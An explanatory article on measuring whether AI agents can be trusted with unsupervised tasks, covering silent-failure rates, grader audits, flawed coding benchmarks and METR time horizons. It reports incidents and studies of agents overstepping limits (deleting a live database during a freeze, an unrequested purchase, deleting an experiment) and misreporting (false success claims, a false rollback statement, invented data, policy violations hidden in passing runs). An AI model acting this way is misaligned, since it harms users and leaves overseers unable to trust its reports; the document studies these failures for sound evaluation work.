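# Measuring whether AI models can be trusted with tasks without supervision

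## What has to be known before a task is handed over

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a database. People use agents to write software, answer customers and analyse data. Increasingly, they hand over a whole task and look only at the finished work and the agent's own account of it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Anthropic of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August.

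Whether it is safe to hand over a task without supervision depends on the agent and the kind of task, and evaluators can measure much of this. They can estimate how often an agent succeeds, how consistent it is across attempts, whether it reports its failures, and whether its stated confidence is informative. It is harder to determine how well test scores predict performance on real work.

### A refund, from instruction to report

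Suppose a customer asks a shop for a refund on a faulty kettle. The shop has connected an agent to its order database and payment system. The agent looks up the order, confirms the customer's identity, reads the refund policy, issues the payment, closes the ticket and reports that the refund is on its way. That single attempt, from instruction to final report, is a *run*. The *transcript* is the full record of the messages, tool calls and tool results in the run.

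A *grader* is the program, person or other model that decides whether the run succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, outlines almost the same task. A program checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and checks the transcript for an identity check and a payment of at most $100. A second language model (an *LLM judge*) assesses whether the agent explained the resolution clearly. The guide defines the agent as the model plus the software that runs it, so a shop that replaces either one has a new agent to test.

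The guide also distinguishes what an agent writes from the state it leaves behind. An agent can finish with "Your flight has been booked" while the airline's database holds no reservation. A *silent failure* is a failed run whose final report does not disclose the failure. The most common kind is *false success*, which *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines as a mismatch between the agent's claim of completion and the actual state of the environment. An *overclaim* is a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. Overclaims can also occur in successful runs, as when the kettle money arrives but the agent never made the identity check it reported. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software tasks, which can succeed even when the agent's report misdescribes the work.

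"Without supervision" means that nobody watches the steps and nobody checks the result before someone uses it. The first condition is already becoming common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check now reviews the agent's actions by default on most plans, where users previously had to approve each one. A shop that lets an agent handle refunds without anyone watching the steps could still have a clerk look up every refund before closing the ticket, and the question here is when the clerk can stop checking.

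### Two incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin had complained shortly before the deletion of invented data and reports, and of false statements about a unit test, a small program that checks code. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

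Lemkin had been delighted with the tool for most of the previous week, so its average success rate might have looked fine. But an average counts the lost database as one failure, the same as a badly placed button. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to success rates in general and propose twelve further metrics. The false statement about the rollback matters separately, because it could have made a recoverable loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it.

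The other incident involved less money. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. His column, which the NZ Herald republished, puts the total at $31.43, of which $13.19 was for the eggs and the rest for delivery, fees, a tip and a bag. Operator reported $19.68. OpenAI's safeguards required the agent to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and the company acknowledged that it had fallen short of them.

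Operator's model had scored 87% on WebVoyager, a test of web tasks, according to *Computer Use Gains Momentum*. Nobody could have predicted the egg purchase from that score. The agent found eggs, though not cheap ones, and the harm came from buying them, which Fowler had not requested. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, an audit of 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. They identified 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. Some of the 65 occurred in runs that the graders had passed. One agent, short of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment and still got credit for solving its task.

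Lemkin described the Replit agent's behaviour as lying, but an evaluator can count false reports without deciding whether they are lies. Such a count supports trust that the agent is able to do this kind of task and that it discloses the failure when it has not done it. These tests do not establish that a model has no hostile aims, because a model with a harmful goal would get excellent scores if it behaved well whenever a task resembled a test. Rabanser and colleagues also exclude value alignment and adversarial attacks from their measures.

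### When skipping the check pays

The clerk's decision comes down to five quantities:

- *p*, the success rate, is the fraction of runs that succeed.
- *s*, the *silent-failure share*, is the fraction of failed runs that are silent failures.
- *L* is the cost of a failure that nobody detects in time.
- *R* is the cost of a failure that somebody knows about, such as doing the refund by hand.
- *C* is the cost of checking one result.

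Suppose the clerk checks everything. Each run costs *C* for the check, and every failure comes to light and costs *R*, so the average cost per run is *C* + (1 − *p*)*R*. Now suppose the clerk checks nothing. Failures that the agent discloses still cost *R*, but the silent ones cost *L*, and the average is (1 − *p*)[*sL* + (1 − *s*)*R*]. Subtracting the parts that the two expressions share leaves a short rule. Skipping the check pays when

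(1 − *p*) × *s* × (*L* − *R*) < *C*.

The product (1 − *p*) × *s* is the fraction of all runs that end in silent failure, and a check saves *L* − *R* each time it catches one.

Take an agent with *p* = 0.95 on a task where *L* is $1,000, *R* is $100 and *C* is $20. In 1,000 runs it fails 50 times, and checking every run costs $20,000. If *s* = 0.5, 25 of the failures are silent and checking saves 25 × ($1,000 − $100) = $22,500, so the clerk should check. If *s* = 0.2, only 10 are silent and checking saves $9,000, so the clerk should not check. The success rate is 95% in both cases, but the decision changes because the agent reports more of its failures in the second.

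Better agents may not be better at reporting failure, so *p* may not be a reliable stand-in for *s*. *CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for computer-use agents, ran two agents on the same 361 tasks. The weaker one reported failure 142 times, and the stronger one never did. The table gives rates calculated from the study's counts, treating false successes as the silent failures. *Claim precision* is the fraction of reported successes that were real.

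| | qwen3.7-plus | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80.3% (290 of 361) | 31.3% (113 of 361) |
| False successes among failed runs | 90% (64 of 71) | 48% (118 of 248) |
| False successes among all runs | 17.7% | 32.7% |
| Claim precision | 80.7% | 44.9% |

The stronger agent is still the better choice because fewer of its runs end in false success. But its silent-failure share is nearly double the weaker agent's. Anyone who assumed that the share had stayed at 48% while the success rate rose would underestimate the remaining risk by almost half. Two agents on one benchmark do not establish a general law about capability and reporting, but they do show that *s* must be measured separately.

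The rule is close to one from factory inspection. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes the statistician W. Edwards Deming's rule for incoming parts, which is to test every part if the fraction of defective ones exceeds the cost of a test divided by the cost of a later repair, and otherwise to test none. In one of his examples, a television maker spent 30 cents testing each circuit to avoid a $30 repair. Testing would have saved money only if more than 1% of circuits were defective. The actual figure was 0.015%, and the company was wasting $17.76 on every set. For agents, the corresponding threshold is *C*/(*L* − *R*). With the numbers above, that is about 2.2% silent failures among all runs. The rule for agents includes *s* because an agent, unlike a circuit, can report some of its own defects at no cost.

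### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that every result would otherwise be checked. In practice, a clerk who reads "I could not process this refund" doesn't need to check whether the refund failed, and would check only the reported successes. The comparison is then between *C* and (1 − claim precision) × (*L* − *R*). If the agent reports every real success as a success, the two cases above come to $23.08 and $9.38 per checked run, and neither decision changes. The gap between the two versions of the rule is wider for less reliable agents.

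The rule also assumes that checks are perfect. If a clerk catches only 80% of silent failures, the saving falls from $22.50 to $18 and under the rule the check is no longer worth its cost, although the agent is as risky as before. The arithmetic is correct, but it may be a better reason to improve the check than to drop it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who chooses how much to delegate and how hard to verify. In the model, a tiny difference in skill at spotting errors can move a rational worker from verifying the AI's output to passing it on unread. The employer can lose from this switch even when the worker gains, because the two bear different losses. In the paper's main illustration, a failure means a loss of 6 units for the worker and 12 for the institution, so the formula's result can depend on whose loss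 is used as *L*.

The assumption that costs are known is probably the weakest. *L* has to be the average cost of silent failures, which may well be worse than the rest. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate 23 kinds of agent failure, and the users tended to expect the kinds they judged more severe to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). These ratings reflect perceptions rather than measured losses. But a few disasters are enough to change the answer, and an evaluator who has never seen one will not know to include it in *L*. The agent with *s* = 0.2 seemed safe to leave alone at $9 per run. If one in forty of its silent failures costs $50,000 and the others $1,000, then *L* is $2,225, the left side of the rule rises to $21.25, and the clerk should go back to checking.

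Deming's version of the criterion holds only for a process under continuous monitoring, with no batches from periods when the process was out of control, as the quality engineer Papadakis stressed in 1985. This condition matters for agents too, because they change whenever a supplier updates the model, and the mix of tasks also changes. A shop that stops checking every refund should therefore keep checking a sample, as manufacturers do. The rule also covers only a check at the end of a run, which would have come too late to prevent the deletion of the Replit database. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) addresses the separate problem of when to confirm steps during a run, which involves a tradeoff between the burden of frequent confirmations and the effort of recovering from an error.

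### The quantities to measure

The organisation that hands over the work has to supply *C*, *R* and *L*, though a test of the agent may at most give some examples of how badly a run can go. The test has to estimate *p* and *s*, using tasks that resemble the real ones and a grader that checks the resulting state as well as the report. It should also show how much outcomes vary between repeated runs and under changed conditions, since one average may combine refunds that always work with refunds that work half the time. If the agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures, the shop can check only the refunds where confidence is below a threshold, set separately for each task. All of these estimates then need to be compared with the results of delegated work in actual use.

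The silent-failure share, *s*, is hard to estimate because only failed runs provide information about it. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time will fail about five times in a 100-run test, so the estimate of *s* rests on about five runs. Suppose the true share is 0.5, so that 2.5% of all runs are silent failures and the rule calls for checking. A 100-run test still has about a 54% chance of finding two or fewer silent failures, which would put the observed rate below the 2.2% threshold and wrongly suggest that the clerk can stop checking.

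## Choosing test tasks and deciding what counts as success

Before the first run, an evaluator has to choose the test tasks and decide what counts as success on each. Mistakes in either choice distort both *p* and *s*, and more runs do not correct them.

### Drawing tasks from the work

The best source of test tasks is usually work that people have already done. A shop can take a random sample of last quarter's refund requests, copy the database as it stood before each one, and let the agent handle the request on the copy. The sample should be random because the requests that are easiest to turn into tests may not be typical. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took the 18 programming tasks in its *Research Update* (2025) from two large open-source projects, but had to leave out any task for which the original programmer had not written tests. METR acknowledged that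 tasks with many tests may be more clearly scoped than ordinary programming work.

A random sample of 100 requests may contain very few of the rare kinds, such as claims made after the return period. The shop can test a larger proportion of these than it sees in practice, then weight the results by each kind's actual share of requests. Suppose 90% of requests are ordinary and 10% are late claims, and the agent handles 48 of 50 ordinary requests correctly (96%) but only 35 of 50 late ones (70%). The unweighted average is 83%, but the expected success rate in use is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 70% = 93.4%. The shop might do better to treat the two kinds as separate tasks and delegate only the ordinary requests.

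Each task must also contain enough information for the agent to solve it, and the agent must not have access to the answer. METR read all 18 task descriptions to check that none relied on private knowledge. It excluded several runs in which the agent found the human programmer's solution online. A shop's own records have an advantage because a model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

### A criterion the user would accept

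For a refund, success might mean that the right customer received the right amount, the agent checked the customer's identity first, and nothing else in the database changed. The clerk who now handles refunds should agree that a run meeting these conditions needs no further work. METR used a similar standard for code, judging whether the project could merge it into its main version without substantial extra work.

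The success criterion should not include requirements the agent had no way of knowing. If the accounts department wants a particular code on every refund, either the instructions should mention the code or the grader should accept refunds without it.

Tasks where the agent should refuse a request need special care. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, with a language model playing the customer, and its grader mainly checks the final state of a database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks, because an unchanged database is the right result whenever the agent should refuse. Running a do-nothing agent through a new test is an easy way to find this flaw. Test designers can fix it by requiring some evidence of work, such as looking up the booking and giving the customer the correct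 reason for the refusal.

### Graders and their errors

| Grader | Main cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests, which run the code an agent wrote | Writing tests for each task; repeat use costs little | Passing incomplete or poor work; failing correct work that differs from the expected solution |
| End-state checks, which compare a database or files with the expected result | Setting up each task; repeat use costs little | Ignoring how the agent got there; failing legitimate alternatives |
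| Expert review | Expert time for every run | Inconsistent verdicts |
| LLM judge | Computing costs for every run, plus expert labels to check the judge | Too strict or too lenient, depending on the model |

Programs grade consistently, but their rules may be wrong. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which compared graders on more than 1,300 runs by web agents, found that rule-based checks rejected many runs that experts considered valid. Experts can recognise an unexpected solution, but having them read a run of several hundred steps is expensive. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) gives this cost as the reason many researchers use LLM judges instead.

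Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, measured how accurately LLM judges evaluate agents operating Android phones. Nine graduate students labelled 931 runs, and pairs of students agreed on 88.4% of verdicts before discussing their differences. Judges built on five models matched the final labels between 76% and 91% of the time. More elaborate judges were not reliably better. With GPT-5-mini, a simple judge that received 48 screenshots per run matched the labels 90.8% of the time and used about 3,500 tokens (the units by which suppliers charge for models), while a more complex judge matched them 90.6% of the time and used 21,900 tokens.

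The judges also erred in different directions. Among the runs that nearly all of them got wrong, one model mostly marked good runs as failures and another mostly passed bad ones. Confident wording in an agent's report can also mislead a judge. About half of the 931 runs were failures, so the accuracy figures make the judges look more useful than they would be for an agent that rarely fails. If an agent fails 5% of the time and the judge is wrong about 9% of runs, the judge makes more mistakes than the agent, and its raw verdicts are a poor measure of *p*.

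### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Automated tests check whether code works, but the people who run a software project usually want more than working code. In the 2025 comparison, METR gave its 18 tasks to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the original programmers' tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's patches (proposed changes to the code) and judged none ready to merge.

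Eleven of the 15 patches had failed the tests anyway, so that result is less dramatic than it sounds. The other four had passed but still needed work. All four lacked adequate tests for the new code, three had poor documentation, and one did not fully do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four patches, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken.

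In March 2026 METR published a larger comparison that used real maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task gives an agent an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) and runs hidden tests on the agent's patch. Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote the patches. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

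Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68 = 50%, which means they accept its patches half as often as the human-written ones.

After this adjustment, maintainer acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some patches had poor code quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's conventions, while others broke other code or failed to fix the issue. The reasons for rejection differed between models. The step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality,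 and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. Objections to minor details do not seem to explain the gap, because the results were very similar when METR counted any patch that the maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

The automated score also rose faster than acceptance, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5), but this is weak evidence of a widening gap. The difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1) when METR kept only the models that led the field when they were released, and acceptance rose faster than the automated score in scikit-learn.

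The agents had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR also expects that better prompting could resolve many of the problems, so it does not conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. A single attempt is still the right condition for testing delegation without supervision, because nobody will be there to ask for changes. A more serious limitation is that the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

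A more recent benchmark uses the maintainers' standard directly. *FrontierCode* (2026), a summary by the software vendor Hyrax, reports that the company Cognition had more than 20 maintainers write the criteria, and that in June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks. This low score on deliberately difficult work does not show whether the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments has narrowed.

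### Good work that fails the tests

Automated tests can also reject work that a user would accept. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description did not mention. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One description mentioned a single bug, but the original programmer had fixed three at once, and the tests checked all three fixes.

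The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, on which a strong model had struggled. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. An agent without inside knowledge would therefore find it hard to score much above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Some models had inside knowledge of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model identified the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced details of some original fixes or task descriptions, which indicates that they had seen them in training. OpenAI cited this exposure and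 the flawed tests as its reasons for no longer reporting scores on the benchmark, and it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

METR's maintainers had found less evidence that tests reject good patches. They reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found valid ones for only one issue. But with so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%, and a patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad. If the tests in METR's sample rejected good patches more often than the review found, the 24-point gap is somewhat too large.

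In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, which had lasted five months, as Ganhotra recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents confirmed 200 of these as broken, with a researcher making the final judgement, and a separate group of engineers confirmed 249. Many had the same flaws as before. *swe bench pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the full set that classed 15–24% of tasks as unsolvable, a narrower category than broken.

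The SWE-Bench Pro audit also found tests that checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged this the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. The best score on the benchmark had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks could contribute at most 70 points, so at least ten points came from broken tasks. In those tasks, either the tests passed a fix they should have failed, or the model guessed or remembered details that the task didn't state.

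Both audits were better suited to finding correct solutions that fail the tests than incorrect ones that pass. OpenAI chose which SWE-bench Verified tasks to audit because a model kept failing them, and its engineers saw only the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the filter had flagged. Ganhotra adds that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so nobody else can recalculate a model's score on just the sound tasks.

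### Successes that break the rules

An end-state check can confirm that a refund went through, but not that the agent was allowed to issue it or told the customer the truth. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined this on τ-bench by running agents built on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task. It found violations in 27–78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes.

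GPT-5 acted as the judge of violations. For each run it received the company's policy, the expected solution and the full transcript, and it checked whether the agent

- followed the policy in its actions,
- described the policy correctly,
- did what it claimed to have done,
- reported data accurately,
- respected the customer's stated wishes, and
- answered the customer's questions.

One violation was enough to disqualify a run. The effect on success rates was large, and in retail it reversed the order of Kimi and Mistral:

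| | Retail, τ-bench score | Retail, no violations | Airline, τ-bench score | Airline, no violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

In one airline run, a customer insisted that she was a Gold member. The GPT-5 agent looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, and then transferred her to a human colleague with a note that described her as Gold. The agent had changed nothing in the database, so the run got full marks. In another run, the Kimi agent rebooked a passenger correctly but gave the departure time as 5 pm instead of 11 pm.

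The judge was fairly reliable about the violations it reported. Cao and colleagues confirmed 134 of a random 150 by hand, then reviewed all 131 airline successes with reported violations and upheld 94–95% of them for each model. They did not hand-check the runs that the judge cleared, so the number of violations it missed is unknown. The benchmark itself caused a few violations. In one case, the simulated customer confirmed a new booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the booking. The policy allowed the booking, but τ-bench would have failed the run for changing the database if the agent had made it.

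A bigger problem is that the 27–78% figure gives every violation the same weight. One Mistral agent charged a customer $209 after agreeing on $69, which is plainly worse than leaving a minor question unanswered. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench, a related test. But one very common type was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same step, which few shops would consider a reason to reject a refund. Evaluators should decide in advance which violations are serious enough to turn a success into a failure.

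Programs can check some of these rules without a judge. *MANTRA* (2026) turns written procedures into conditions such as "this tool call must come before that one". It tested six models on 285 tasks. None reached very high compliance, and most failed checks involved a step that the agent had skipped.

### Auditing a grader

An evaluator can measure a grader's errors in both directions with a modest amount of expert time:

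1. Draw one random sample from the runs that the grader passed and another from those it failed.
2. Mix the two samples and hide the grader's verdicts and the names of the models. Add some past work by people that users accepted, as METR did, to see how consistent the experts are.
3. Have two experts grade each run separately against the criterion and then settle their disagreements.
4. Calculate the share of good runs in each sample and use the two shares to correct the score.

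Suppose a grader passes 800 of 1,000 refund runs, and experts regrade 100 of the passes and 100 of the fails. They find that 85 of the passes and 20 of the fails were good. The estimated number of real successes is 0.85 × 800 + 0.20 × 200 = 720, which lowers the success rate from 80% to 72%. The standard error is about 3 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 66% to 78%. The estimated number of failures rises from 200 to 280. About 120 of these are bad refunds that the grader had passed. If the agent reported them as done, they are silent failures that were not counted in the original estimate of *s*.

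The experts could instead have graded 200 runs chosen at random from the whole test and ignored the grader. The standard error would have been 3.2 points, hardly any worse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with real data. On a set of chatbot comparisons, none of seven LLM judges was accurate enough to make corrected scores more precise than human labels alone. An audit is more useful when the evaluator wants to reuse the grader.

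For that purpose, Lee and colleagues recommend a formula from medical testing. Let *a* be the fraction of runs that the grader passes, *q*₁ the fraction of good runs that it passes, and *q*₀ the fraction of bad runs that it fails. Then

corrected success rate = (*a* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

In the refund example, the grader passed 680 of the estimated 720 good runs and failed 160 of the estimated 280 bad ones, so *q*₁ is 94.4%, *q*₀ is 57.1%, and the formula again gives 72%. These fractions have to come from the estimated totals. The raw audit counts (85 of 105 good runs passed, 80 of 95 bad runs failed) would give 98.5%, because the audit oversampled runs the grader failed. The formula reduces to METR's division by 68% when a grader accepts 68% of good work and no bad work.

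Now suppose the supplier updates the agent and the grader passes 88% of its runs. With the old values of *q*₁ and *q*₀, the corrected success rate is 87.5%. But this assumes the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes with the new agent. If the new agent's bad refunds look more convincing and the grader catches only 40% of them, the true rate is about 81%.

Errors of this kind can even reverse a comparison between two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small language models on multiple-choice biology questions. The judges were much better at separating right from wrong answers for one model than for the other. When Fiedler applied a single set of error rates to both, a corrected estimate favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. He recommends estimating the grader's error rates separately for each model before applying shared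 rates, so the shop should have experts regrade a fresh sample after the update.

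## Estimating success by length of task

Even an accurate success rate applies only to the mix of tasks in the test. Agents tend to fail more often as tasks get longer, so an agent that passes 90% of a test of ten-minute tasks may do badly on a task that takes a day. METR summarizes this pattern with a *time horizon*, the task length, in human expert time, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% version.

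### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the suite of 228 tasks that METR adopted in January 2026. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. One of the longer tasks is to speed up a program for testing stock trades by writing custom code for graphics chips, which takes a programmer about eight hours (Timothy B. Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

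METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. The agent attempts each task about six times. A program scores each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers then look for runs that broke the rules.
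3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The hours in a 10-hour horizon are the time a person would take to do the task, used as a measure of its difficulty, not the time an agent can work alone. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The misreading is easy to find, even on pages that collect the figures. For example, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the measure as how long a system can work before it needs human intervention.

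Many short jobs don't add up to one long task. If a shop has 200 refunds to process and each takes five minutes, it is delegating a five-minute task 200 times, not a 17-hour task.

### The cost of a stricter standard

With the slope expressed per doubling of task length, METR's curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* × log₂(*h*/*t*))),

where *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%. Each time the task becomes half as long, the odds of success (the number of successes per failure) grow by a factor of e^*b*. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any required success rate:

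*t* = *h* / 2^(ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / *b*).

Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an illustrative slope of 0.6. Every halving of the task multiplies its odds by about 1.8. A success rate of 80% means four successes per failure, which takes 2.3 halvings and brings the length down to about two hours. Higher standards are much more expensive:

| Required success rate | Successes per failure | Halvings needed | Longest task |
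|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 10 hours |
| 80% | 4 | 2.3 | 2 hours |
| 90% | 9 | 3.7 | 47 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 4.9 | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 7.7 | 3 minutes |

Real slopes are in this region. The next table uses values that Metavert took from METR's data file in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. At a slope of 0.6, the ratio in the last column would be 5.0.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
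|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4 h) | 49 min (21–105 min) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6 h) | 66 min (32–132 min) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6 h) | 70 min (27–170 min) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6 h) | 90 min (52–159 min) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8 h) | 54 min (24–109 min) | 6.3 |
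| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 h (8.5–55 h) | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7 h) | 5.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 50% success is nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its horizon at 80% success is shorter. The confidence intervals overlap so much that this reversal may be due to chance. Still, the 80% figures are more useful for choosing an agent to work unsupervised, since few people would hand a task to an agent that fails at it half the time.

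The formula stops being useful at a 99% success rate. Extending the curves of the same two models gives about three minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 19 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6, but there is little evidence for either number. METR does not publish 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and time. A few broken tasks would also have a large effect. If 1% of the short tasks were impossible, a perfect agent would score 99%. Even for a single kind of task, confirming a 99% success rate takes hundreds of runs.

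The shape of the curve is another reason for doubt. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, yet agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. In the illustration above, however, success rises from 93% to 99% as tasks shrink from 30 minutes to three.

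### What 50% meant for GPT-5

A success rate of 50% could mean that an agent completes half of the tasks every time, or that it completes each task half of the time. METR found a mix of the two when it looked at how GPT-5, released in August 2025, did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. These tasks were close to the model's horizon, which METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

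A second attempt would therefore have helped little on a third of these tasks. Another third might have been good candidates for delegation if someone could have recognised them in advance, but their length did not distinguish them from the others. The phrase "every run" also calls for some caution when there are only about six runs, because an agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task has a 53% chance of succeeding six times in a row.

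The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. If length alone determined the chance of success and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs in METR's data would have been all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. Much of the difference comes from something about the individual task other than how long it takes a person.

### Too few long tasks

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. Its suite had just grown from 170 to 228 tasks, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* already called it nearly saturated. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its results page saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

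Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and five take 16 or more. METR had measured human times for five of the 31 and used estimates for the others. Its later analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 12 hours could plausibly take three.

Because there are so few long tasks, each one strongly affects the estimate. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, before correcting a statistical error. Joel Becker of METR told Timothy Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed that estimate to something like eight or 20 hours. The choice of tasks also affects estimates of shorter horizons. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR re-estimated it on the larger suite.

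Longer tasks would help, but timing programmers on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt it.

### How the analysis changes the answer

The choice of curve adds further uncertainty. In March 2026 METR tried several reasonable alternatives, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

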